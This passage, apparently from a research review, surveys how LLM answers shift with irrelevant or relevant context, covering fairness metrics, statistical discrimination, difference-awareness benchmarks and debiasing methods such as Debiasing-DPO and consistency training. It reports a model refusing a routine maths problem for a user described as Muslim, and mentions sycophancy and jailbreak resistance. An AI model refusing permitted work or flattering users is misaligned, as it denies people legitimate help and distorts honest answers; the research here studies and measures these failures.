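| Agent's religion, by name only | 6.3% |
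| Agent's gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Agent's past performance scores | 9.0% |
| Agent's religion, by name and phrases | 9.2% |
| Description of the customer | 9.6% |
| Agent's ethnicity, by name and phrases | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Names and pronouns flipped no more decisions than style changes did, so these figures give little reason to think the models reacted to identity specifically. Coaching notes, such as "needs more empathy", had a much larger effect, which rewording is unlikely to explain. The comparison is only approximate because the style changes were not matched in length to the other edits and could sometimes be relevant to the question.

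### Different signals of the same race

A model that responds to race itself should respond similarly however a prompt conveys race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested this with requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation with a real user from that group, or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, a small open model.

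For each prompt, researchers measured how much adding a signal, such as a name or dialect, changed the model's answer. They then calculated the correlation across prompts between the changes caused by different signals, where 1 is a perfect match. Different lists of Black names produced almost identical changes, with a correlation of about 0.99. The changes caused by dialect matched those from other signals of race much less closely, at about 0.49.

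The type of signal also mattered more than the race it conveyed. The changes produced by Black and white versions of the same signal had a correlation of about 0.98, while those produced by different signals of the same race had an average correlation of 0.66. Much of the effect of adding a name may therefore come from adding any line about the user, whatever the name is. A high correlation doesn't rule out a racial gap, though, because lowering every Black user's suggested salary by $1,000 wouldn't change the correlation.

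Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared the average answers as well. These usually differed little between Black and white users when names or earlier conversations signalled race, but often differed when dialect or explicit labels did. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on the same questions, some signals made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely.

A model doesn't always infer the attribute that a prompt is meant to signal. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 15% from dialect, 5% to 12% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A test based on names may thus find no racial gap because the model rarely connects the name with a race.

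The signals also carry information other than the attribute. Earlier conversations raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, while the dialect version lowered it by 0.65 of a grade. Reading level affected the answers even after Tonneau and colleagues accounted for race.

This last result complicates the distinction between discrimination and instability. If one group tends to write in shorter sentences and a model gives different advice when sentences are shorter, the group's outcomes will differ even if the model ignores race. With a paraphrase control, this would count as sensitivity to wording, but a group fairness metric would still show a gap.

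### A stereotype score that moves with the year

Incidental context can also change the result of a bias test. The StereoSet benchmark offers a stereotyped option, an option that contradicts the stereotype and an unrelated one. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept the options the same and added a setting that varied in country, in year, in whether the remark was gossip or a direct statement, and in whether the observer was similar to the person addressed. The models had to choose the option that "most people would consider typical".

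In a test with 50 items and 360 settings, DeepSeek v3.2 chose the stereotype between 60% and 76% of the time, depending on the country and year. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the rate for all six models by 3 to 9 percentage points, but the increase was significant for only four. In a test with 4,229 items, all eight models chose stereotypes significantly more often when the scene was set in 1990.

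Other effects were less stable. Gossip significantly raised the rate for five of the six models in the detailed test, but lowered it for Llama and Mistral models on some items in the larger test. An observer unlike the person addressed raised Grok 4.1's rate by 11.7 points in the detailed test but lowered it by 0.7 points on the same type of item in the larger test. A single score from either test would therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

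Basu and Chakraborty accept that the question may measure what a model knows about stereotypes and not whether it endorses them. That makes the effect of the year hard to call a bias, because what most people consider typical may differ between 1990 and 2030, and the right answer could differ too.

The same problem affects their hiring example. GPT-3.5 chose a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, 20% of the time for jobs in 2024 and 2% of the time for jobs in earlier decades. The prompt asked whom most hiring managers would prefer in that time and place, so a model that gave the same answer for both periods might have been ignoring the date, which is relevant to the question.

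## When should context change the answer?

In a context-swap test, testers change the context in a prompt and count any change in the answer as an error. This is reasonable when a bank's model reacts to a loan applicant's hobby, but a model that ignored a cook's nut allergy when suggesting recipes would be dangerous. Someone therefore has to decide what the ideal response is before a tester can call a change an error.

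### Three classes of context

Some context is irrelevant to the task. Once a bank has an applicant's financial record, it learns nothing useful from whether the applicant plays golf or darts, so its decision should stay the same.

Other context is informative, but using it is forbidden. Suppose that members of one religion repay loans more often than other people with the same income and debts. A lender could predict repayment slightly better by considering religion, but US law prohibits this. The decision should again stay the same, although here the lender loses some accuracy.

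Relevant context should change the answer. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares a Catholic diocese that favours Catholics when hiring a director of religious education with a manager who considers ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. Only the diocese has a legitimate reason to consider identity, so a model that treats the two cases alike gets one of them wrong.

### A trained teacher and a noisy transcript

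The hardest case is the teacher's diploma, which Nam and Demszky treat as spurious. Training probably predicts good teaching, so a statistician might want to use the diploma if the transcript is short and patchy.

Let q be the true quality of the lesson and y the rating that the transcript alone suggests. The transcript is an imperfect measurement, so

y = q + u

where u is random error. Let m be the average quality of lessons by teachers with the same training. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate is

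estimate = r y + (1 − r) m

where r = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of u), calculated among teachers with the same training. A precise transcript has an r near 1, and a useless one has an r of 0.

Suppose trained teachers' lessons average 4.5 and untrained teachers' lessons average 3.5. Two transcripts, one from each kind of teacher, both suggest a score of 4, and r is 0.5. The best estimate is 4.25 for the trained teacher and 3.75 for the untrained one, so training accounts for a difference of half a point. With better transcripts and an r of 0.9, the difference would be only 0.1.

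This reasoning can justify some shift, but probably not the largest ones in the teacher-rating study. Mentioning a teacher's formal education moved Gemini's ratings of instructional support by 1.48 points. With an r of 0.5, that shift would be justified only if trained teachers' lessons were almost three points better on average, on a 1-to-7 scale.

The usual reply is that the task is to rate this lesson, and the teacher's diploma isn't part of it. An examiner who can't read half a page of an exam doesn't add marks because the student went to a good school. On this view, a patchy transcript is a reason to report uncertainty or ask for a better recording.

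Leaving the diploma out also prevents it from being counted twice. A head teacher who receives the rating probably has the teacher's personnel file too. If the head applies the same formula to ratings of 4.25 and 3.75 without realising that they already include training, the estimates become 4.375 and 3.625. The diploma is then worth 0.75 points instead of 0.5.

Ignoring training increases the error, but the increase can be small. If half the teachers are trained, and q and u each have a standard deviation of one point, the typical error rises from 0.71 points to about 0.75.

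The verdict changes if the school wants to predict how well the teacher will perform next year. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which uses the same collection of lessons, notes that the collection includes measures of students' learning as well as experts' scores of the teaching. A model may need different information to predict each of these targets.

One lesson is weaker evidence of how well a teacher will teach next year than of how good that lesson was, since any teacher can have a bad day. Suppose that three fifths of the variation in q comes from lasting differences between teachers and the rest from day-to-day changes. The weight on the transcript falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the estimates become 4.35 and 3.65, and the diploma changes the estimate by 0.7 points. A model that gave the same estimate after a context swap would now be ignoring useful evidence.

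The diploma is informative in both tasks, but the rubric rules out using it in the first. Nam and Demszky are right to count the shifts as errors, because they asked for a rating of the lesson.

### Statistical discrimination

With race or sex in place of training, the same formula describes what economists call statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s to explain how an unprejudiced employer might still treat equally qualified people differently. If a test is noisy and two groups differ in average skill, an employer who wants the most accurate estimate will rate a member of the lower-scoring group below a member of the other group with the same test score.

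Groups can fare differently even if their averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 4, but the test has an r of 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. An applicant who scores 6 gets an estimate of 5.6 in the first group and 5 in the second. The high scorers in the second group lose out because the test measures their group less well. (Its low scorers gain for the same reason.)

Defenders of statistical discrimination point to its accuracy, but it can also satisfy a fairness metric, calibration. If the employer in the earlier example ignores group membership, people with the same score will perform differently on average, at 4.25 in one group and 3.75 in the other, which violates calibration. Using group membership restores calibration, but the model then fails a context swap of the group label. When groups really differ and the evidence is noisy, a model can't both be calibrated and pass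 the context swap.

Critics reply that accuracy on average does not help a skilled applicant whom an employer marks down because of other people's results. The employer's belief may also be false, or may become true because employers act on it. If employers discount the qualifications of one group, its members have less reason to acquire them, and the group's average skill may fall.

Statistics alone can't settle this dispute. In 1989 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a Labor Department practice of adjusting job-test scores by race was scientifically justified. The test's errors hurt minority applicants' job prospects more than other applicants', and the adjustment reduced that harm. Two years later Congress banned the practice with almost no opposition. The evidence about the test hadn't changed much, but lawmakers had decided that employers shouldn't use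 race in this way.

### When treating groups alike is a mistake

Most fairness tests for language models reward identical treatment. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 of these tests and classified 32 as assuming that groups should be treated alike. They argue that models also need "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it.

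The law provides clear examples of when context should change the answer. A synagogue can require its rabbi to be Jewish, but Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini advised treating Catholic and Jewish applicants for the job the same. Anthropic's Claude wrongly answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

Some diseases are more common in people of certain ancestries. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that clinical models can be worse at correcting for racial disparities when they ignore race. This could happen, for example, if doctors record one group's family history less completely, because a blank entry would then be weaker evidence of good health for that group.

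Their benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts. One descriptive question is which of two religious groups had the stronger case for US asylum because of persecution in Mexico. The other four sets are normative, with answers that depend on values. One normative question is who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In each set, half the questions require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them the same.

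Let A be the number of questions on which a model correctly singles out a group, B the number on which it picks the wrong group, and C the number on which it wrongly treats the groups alike. On the questions that call for equal treatment, let W be the number on which it singles out either group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both.

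Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the tests of difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Prompting models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

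Newer models still have trouble with difference awareness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. The researchers had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first label each normative question as calling for equal or different treatment, and then answer it. Of the five prompting methods compared, this one produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

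The labels were often poor. On questions about raising groups' representation in various occupations, eight of the ten models labelled more than 96% of the questions as calling for different treatment, though only half of the questions did. Difference awareness doesn't penalise this mistake. On two of the four question sets, giving models the opposite of the correct label barely changed their scores. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can make models distinguish between groups more often, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in the right cases.

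### The case for strict invariance

Those errors are an argument for requiring models to ignore identity altogether. Pan and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, whether answering various questions correctly required recognising a difference between groups. Its answer was yes in 88.6% of usable responses, although yes was correct for only about half the questions. A model that distinguishes between groups this often may do more harm than one that never does.

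A correct decision can also come with a prejudiced explanation. After Pan and colleagues trained a model to recognise legitimate differences, it correctly accepted the Catholic diocese's preference, but its explanation was that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". The diocese's actual reason is that the job involves teaching the Catholic faith.

Strict invariance is also easier to test, because a tester can change the group and compare the answers without first deciding which differences matter. Testing difference awareness requires an answer key, and people will dispute the key on normative questions. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest that users pick the sets that match their own purposes and values.

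Their scores are meant to show whether a model responds to relevant context, but they can also be highly sensitive to irrelevant context, such as how the tester words the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tried 22 prompt combinations on Llama 3.2 3B. On questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, the model's difference awareness ranged from 0.02 to 0.44 and its contextual awareness from 0.02 to 0.89.

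Strict invariance still seems a sensible default for decisions about individuals, such as lending and most hiring, where the law already restricts the use of identity. It is a poor standard for questions about the law, medicine or the makeup of a workforce, where ignoring a real difference makes the answer false.

### Should an answer depend on who is asking?

Many people want a model to adapt to them, which conflicts with a rule that the asker's identity should never matter. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, told models that the user had one of 31 identities, such as "Muslim" or "a senior citizen". One model, told that the user was Muslim, refused to solve a routine maths problem about renovating and selling a house, and called the activity illegal.

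Most identities lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge and maths, but adding an identity tended to raise GPT-4o's accuracy on general knowledge. Both models are now old. Identity also affected how often models refused unsafe requests. Describing the user as a minor typically made responses safer, which is arguably what a parent would want.

Vijjini and colleagues measure "personalization bias" by how much performance varies across identities:

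bias = √(average of ‖f(u) − μ‖²)

Here f(u) is a model's performance for identity u, μ is the average over all identities, and ‖…‖ is the distance between the two. Performance can include accuracy and safety. The formula counts every difference, so extra caution with a child raises the score just as a wrong answer to a Muslim user does. A model would have to treat children and adults alike to score zero.

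In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two kinds of difference. Their method detects identity terms in a question and asks a language model whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer. It deletes the irrelevant terms before generating the answer. It can then adapt the answer's style to the user, for example by using simpler sentences for a high school student, and check that the meaning hasn't changed.

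If a user mentions being in high school and then asks what marks the covenant for Jewish males, the method should delete the remark about school but keep "Jewish males". It sometimes fails, as when it removed the necessary word "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

Across four benchmarks and three models, the method cut variation between identities by an average of 77%. Much of that reduction follows from the design, because removing the identity makes different users' questions nearly the same. The accuracy result is more informative: accuracy stayed about as high as when the prompt never mentioned identity. People checked 500 of the rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8% of them.

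These benchmarks mostly have fixed right answers, so the asker's identity rarely matters. Advice is harder because the right answer can depend on who is asking. If a 75-year-old asks how to start running, age should affect the training plan as well as the tone. A rule that lets identity change only the style would make that answer worse.

### Selective robustness

A better test would check that a model both ignores irrelevant context and responds to relevant context. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) calls this combination selective robustness. Checking for both prevents a model from passing a context swap by giving the same answer to everything.

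In Greiche and colleagues' pilot study, a model manages emergency supplies for one hospital and must either keep a batch or transfer it to another hospital. The other hospital's manager faces the same choice. In one version, the hospitals share a regional supply arrangement, and in the other they have separate local ones. The researchers predicted more transfers under the regional arrangement. They also wrote each version in four formats: standard prose, alternative prose, bullet points and a table.

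Let p(w, f) be the probability of a transfer in version w with format f. The two measures are

surface sensitivity = average of |p(w, f) − p(w, standard prose)|

responsiveness = average of [p(regional, f) − p(local, f)]

A good model should have low surface sensitivity and positive responsiveness. With minimal or unrelated background, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra generally didn't have both. When the prompt included an explanation of how the supply arrangement applied to the decision, both models responded strongly to the difference between regional and local, and Sol also became more stable across formats.

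In one local scenario, Terra transferred the supplies 89.9% of the time when the prompt used the alternative prose, but at most 0.9% of the time with each of the other three formats. A tester who used only one format could have concluded either that Terra usually shares or that it almost never does, depending on the format.

The pilot covers one scenario and two models from the same company, and no independent reviewer checked that the four formats meant the same thing. Because the payoffs were identical under both arrangements, someone who thinks only payoffs should matter would count the response to the regional arrangement as an error. People who expect a response may still disagree about its size, since the test doesn't establish how many more transfers would be appropriate.

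Models that judge other models' output raise the same issue. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) distinguishes reference information, which may help establish whether an answer is correct, from social cues, which can sway a judge without providing reliable evidence. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), information explaining a user's request consistently improved safety judgements on one of two sets of prompts, while irrelevant information barely changed most judges' overall performance. The latter result is encouraging, but irrelevant information could still flip individual verdicts in both directions without changing overall performance.

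### Moral dilemmas

People may disagree about which changes to a moral question are meaningful. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They then changed the context in one of three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, vividly describing the victims' suffering, or replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

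The added context usually made models more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed rules more strictly in the original dilemmas shifted by about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over several question formats and both orders of the options, which reduces the influence of wording. But they didn't test morally irrelevant additions, so adding any text at all might have caused some of the shift.

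One can dispute whether any of this context is spurious. Someone who believes that all lives count equally might say it makes no difference whether the hostages are strangers or relatives, while someone who believes in special duties to family would say it does. A vivid description of screams may add nothing to what the reader already knew, or it may convey how serious the suffering is.

Matching human judgement wouldn't show that a model was right either, because people's reactions may themselves be biased. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, all three kinds of context shifted people's answers too. Relationships shifted them most, by 12.2 points, and spelled-out benefits least, by 8.3 points, whereas most models responded most to the benefits.

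Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be. They describe three positions: models should decline to answer moral dilemmas, apply rules consistently, or weigh circumstances as people do. Someone who wants consistent rules would see the measured shifts as a fault, but someone who wants models to weigh circumstances would worry about a model that showed none.

### Who decides what is relevant?

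Rubric writers have largely decided what counts in a lesson rating. Lawmakers have done the same for many lending and hiring decisions, and medical researchers can test whether a patient's ancestry predicts a disease. Moral dilemmas have no comparable authority. Before swapping the context, testers should therefore state who decided what counts and whether they expect the answer to change, and if so, in which direction and by roughly how much.

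Demographic parity has this problem too. Although it compares only the rates of favourable decisions, it requires a judgement that those rates should match. In the earlier example of Model A, each group has 300 loan applicants, of whom 60% in the first group and 40% in the second would repay. The bank could equalize approval rates at 60% by lending to 60 people in the second group who wouldn't repay, or at 40% by refusing 60 people in the first group who would.

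Whether that is fair depends partly on why the groups differ. If past discrimination lowered the second group's incomes, equal rates might help repair the damage. But a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off.

The same judgement appears in the difference-awareness benchmark. One question asks whether there should be a conscious effort to raise the representation of Black or white Americans among university and college teachers. The expected answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented in that job. For sewing machine operators, where representation is more balanced, the expected answer is neither. Someone who thinks unequal representation can arise fairly might answer "neither" both times, but would be marked wrong on the first question.

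## What makes models less sensitive, and does it make them fairer to groups?

A lender that approves everyone makes useless decisions, but no hobby or flattering note can sway it. It also satisfies demographic parity, because both groups have an approval rate of 100%, and equalized odds, because it approves every qualified and every unqualified applicant in both groups. It would fail calibration if 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, since the approved people in each group would then repay at different rates. If the groups repay equally often, it satisfies calibration too.

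A method that reduces context sensitivity can therefore look successful when it has merely stopped the model from responding to any differences in the prompt. A model can also give nearly everyone the same answer without any such method. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to screen résumés for an IT job with more than 200 applicants and 10 interview places. The model rejected nearly everyone, so interview rates could hardly differ between groups. When the prompt specified 20 places, the model accepted 39% of candidates, and its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

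Tests of a mitigation method should therefore report accuracy alongside sensitivity and group gaps.

### Instructions, averaging and chain-of-thought

The easiest methods change how people use the model without changing the model itself. In their teacher-rating study, Nam and Demszky tested four of these on GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B: adding the instruction "Only consider information relevant to the task", averaging five ratings of the same prompt, splitting the transcript into quarters and averaging the ratings of each, and having the model write out its reasoning before rating. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were when the prompt described the teacher as experienced instead of new.

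| Model and rating | No measure | Instruction | Averaging | Splitting | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, classroom management | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, instructional support | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, classroom management | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Llama 8B, instructional support | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

The instruction made little consistent difference. Averaging had mixed results, since it removes noise but not a consistent shift. Splitting nearly doubled the effect on Llama's ratings, possibly because a quarter of a lesson is weaker evidence, so the model relies more on information about the teacher.

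Chain-of-thought worked best, reducing the effects in this table by 17% to 77%, but it increased others. GPT-5 rated classroom management 0.36 points higher when the person asking was the teacher rather than a coach, and this gap grew to 0.49 points with written reasoning. Nam and Demszky suspect that the context shapes the reasoning as well as the score. In one of their examples, GPT-5 called a classroom "orderly and learning-focused" when the prompt described the teacher as experienced, but wrote of "noticeable leakage" in the same lesson when the prompt described the teacher as new.

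### Rewriting the text before judging it

When the context is a separate sentence, the simplest remedy is to leave it out. For example, a school could send the model the transcript without the teacher's file. This doesn't work when the context runs through the whole text, as gender does in a biography full of names and pronouns.

Cotta and Maddison designed out-of-context prompting for such texts. Suppose a model has to decide whether a biography describes a nurse or a surgeon, and gender should not affect the answer. The method has five steps:

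1. The model guesses the occupation from the original biography.
2. It rewrites the biography to hide every sign of the person's gender.
3. A random draw picks "male" or "female", and the model rewrites the text again to include that gender.
4. The model answers the original question about the new text.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run again, usually for three rounds in total, and the most common answer wins.

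Because the new gender is random, a perfect rewrite would contain no trace of the original one. Both rewriting prompts include the guess from step 1 to help the model keep the evidence about the job, but the model may not reveal the guess. This is also a weakness, because if the model wrongly guesses that a female surgeon is a nurse, it may rewrite her biography to fit.

Cotta and Maddison tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all now old. For each task they measured the largest gap in the rate of "yes" answers between two contexts. Depending on the task, this was either an equalized odds gap, among cases with the same true label, or a demographic parity gap, among all cases. These are averages over their 27 combinations of model and context:

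| Type of gap | Combinations | Gap narrowed in | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 15 | 14 | 16.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Demographic parity | 12 | 9 | 11.1 points | 4.4 points |

The equalized odds results come from real biographies, online comments and clinical notes, so they show that reducing sensitivity can narrow gaps even when the texts about each group differ. Each gap is estimated from only about 50 texts per group and label and could easily be off by 10 points, but improvement in 14 of 15 combinations is unlikely to be luck.

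The parity results are weaker evidence about fairness to groups of people, because most of the improvement came from product reviews, where the two "groups" are positive and negative reviews. In the hypothetical decisions about people, the average gap fell only from 4.9 to 3.1 points.

Accuracy stayed fairly stable. Cotta and Maddison measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On average the method changed this score by no more than 0.05, and the largest loss was 0.10. The main drawback is the extra computing, since three rounds take about ten calls to the model instead of one.

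They also tried six instructions to avoid bias, such as a warning that considering demographics is illegal. Five narrowed the gap in fewer than half of the combinations. The sixth, which asked the model to think about how to avoid stereotyping, narrowed it in 14 of 27. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting narrowed it in 13 of 27.

Language models sometimes carry an irrelevant word into their answer. For example, when GPT-4o mini was told that a man likes koalas, it gave his favourite food as "eucalyptus salad". A separate test of individual cases found that out-of-context prompting made people who differed only in such a detail more likely to get the same answer. This generally worked better when the rewriting model received more background facts, but it never made answers fully independent of such details (full counterfactual invariance).

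### Training a model to prefer its neutral reasoning

Rewriting every text is expensive, and a company can't stop users from adding irrelevant facts to their own prompts. Nam and Demszky therefore developed a training method, Debiasing-DPO, that teaches a model to ignore such facts. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a chosen response over a rejected one.

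For each training transcript, the model writes its reasoning and a rating twice, once with a sentence about the teacher's experience in the prompt and once without it. The response written without the sentence is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", so nobody has to judge which is better. Training then uses the prompt that includes the sentence and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

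For any response y, let

h(y) = log [π(y | X, C, Q) / π₀(y | X, C, Q)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. X, C and Q are the transcript, the added context and the question, as before. If training has made y more likely, h(y) is positive. The DPO loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L_DPO = −log σ(β [h(chosen) − h(rejected)])

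where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β, which Nam and Demszky set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts.

At the start of training, both values of h are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. It also falls to 0.63 if the chosen response drops to a tenth of its original probability and the rejected one to a fortieth. Both responses are then less likely, so other responses must have become more likely, and these could give the same number for every lesson.

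To prevent this, Debiasing-DPO adds a second loss based on the expert's score y*:

L_SFT = −log π(y* | X, Q)

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The total loss is L_DPO + 0.1 × L_SFT.

Nam and Demszky compared their method with two earlier uses of DPO that lack the second loss. One takes the expert's score as the chosen response, and the other takes the model's output when the prompt omits the context. They trained four small models with each method. In five of the eight runs, the trained model gave every lesson the same rating. In the other three, its ratings barely correlated with the experts'.

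Debiasing-DPO avoided this collapse. The table shows its effect on ratings of instructional support. The shift is how much the teacher's experience changed the rating, and the error is the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the ratings typically were from the expert's score.

| Model | Shift | Rank correlation with experts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 1.71 → 1.49 |
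| Llama 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 2.45 → 1.23 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.23 | 1.51 → 1.80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.21 | 2.46 → 2.20 |

On average, the shift fell by 84% and the rank correlation rose by 52%. Every model's shift fell by at least 80%, but much of the average gain in correlation came from Llama 8B, whose correlation more than doubled from near zero. The other three models gained about 16% on average. Qwen 7B's error grew, and all four models remained poor raters.

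How accurate a method looks also depends on the measure used. For Llama 3B, both earlier DPO methods produced smaller errors (1.12 and 1.18) than Debiasing-DPO, although their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' rankings. A model that always predicts a rating near the middle of the scale can have a small error without distinguishing better teaching from worse.

Training for accuracy alone can make a model more sensitive to irrelevant context. Supervised fine-tuning on the experts' scores raised Llama 8B's correlation to 0.29, higher than Debiasing-DPO did, but it also increased the effect of the teacher's experience from 0.23 points to 1.20.

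### Does the training carry over to other contexts?

The training covered only statements about experience, but it also shrank the effects of related facts about a teacher's education and certification in 11 of 12 cases. Sometimes it overcorrected. A graduate degree and a prestigious certification made almost no difference to Llama 8B's ratings before training, but lowered them by 0.27 points afterward.

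It carried over less reliably to other kinds of context:

| Model | Asker's role | Asker's rating | White woman minus Black man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −0.06 → 0.19 | 1.22 → 0.92 | −0.47 → −0.07 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 → 0.31 | 3.22 → 3.83 | −0.11 → −0.24 |
| Llama 3B | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.38 | −0.46 → −0.01 |
| Llama 8B | 0.06 → 0.62 | 1.32 → 0.50 | −0.11 → 0.04 |

The effect of the user's own rating on Qwen 7B rose from 3.22 points to 3.83, on a scale that spans only six points. Nam and Demszky suggest that experience and education both influence the model by implying competence, while a user's opinion influences it in another way. They recommend training on many kinds of context.

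They also describe the training as less effective for race and sex, but their figures are better than that suggests. In three of the four models, the difference between white women and Black men fell below 0.1 points, though no training example mentioned race or sex. So training on a context unrelated to identity can sometimes reduce an identity effect too, but Qwen 7B's result shows that a school couldn't count on it.

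The paper's appendix lists the same 20 training statements about highly experienced teachers under both the positive and the negative heading. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the training used only those statements, the models were never trained to ignore an unfavourable one.

### Consistency training

Debiasing-DPO is one of several methods that train a model to give the same answer with irrelevant context as it gives without it. Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced an early example, bias-augmented consistency training, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, then added a user's suggested answer to each question and trained the model to give its original response. Unlike DPO, this method doesn't use rejected responses.

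Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed to it. After training on prompts that suggested an answer, the figure for that kind of cue fell from 23% to 3%. For eight other cues, such as a black square that marked the right option in earlier examples, it fell from 43% to 27% on average. Training the model on its own answers to ordinary questions also lowered that average, to 38%, so some of the drop did not come from training on cues.

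Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. Training the model to ignore a user's suggestion did not make its answers more consistent when researchers paraphrased the questions.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind later applied the idea to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They also tried matching the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. They first ran the model on a question without the user's opinion and copied its activations into a run on the same question with the opinion. With the copied activations, Gemma 2 2B resisted wrong suggestions 86% of the time, up from 49%. They then trained models to produce similar activations without this copying, which reduced sycophancy about as much as training on outputs did.

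All these methods assume that the model behaves well without the cue. If its original answer is wrong, training makes it give that wrong answer more consistently. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that such training can worsen existing misbehaviour. It proposes the looser target of giving the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a teacher model receives the question without the user's opinion and guides a student model whose prompt includes the opinion.

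A good method should also leave a model able to use a correct suggestion. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods: matching outputs, activations, attention patterns, and rates. Before training, on questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, it followed a suggested answer more than half the time, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. After training, it followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

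How much this matters is debatable. The suggestions came with no evidence, and 80% of those in the training data were wrong, so ignoring them all was a sensible policy for a model to learn. But it would be a problem if the model also ignored a coach who pointed out something it had missed in the transcript.

How well the training worked also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues always placed it before the question in training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. Varying the position during training helped when the suggestion came at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came first.

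One of their results is a mild case of the constant-answer trap. After rate matching, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model that usually answers D seems to resist suggestions of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allowed for this tendency, rate matching removed only 18% of the harmful effect when the suggestion came just after the answer options, while matching outputs removed 36%.

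### Editing race and gender inside a hiring model

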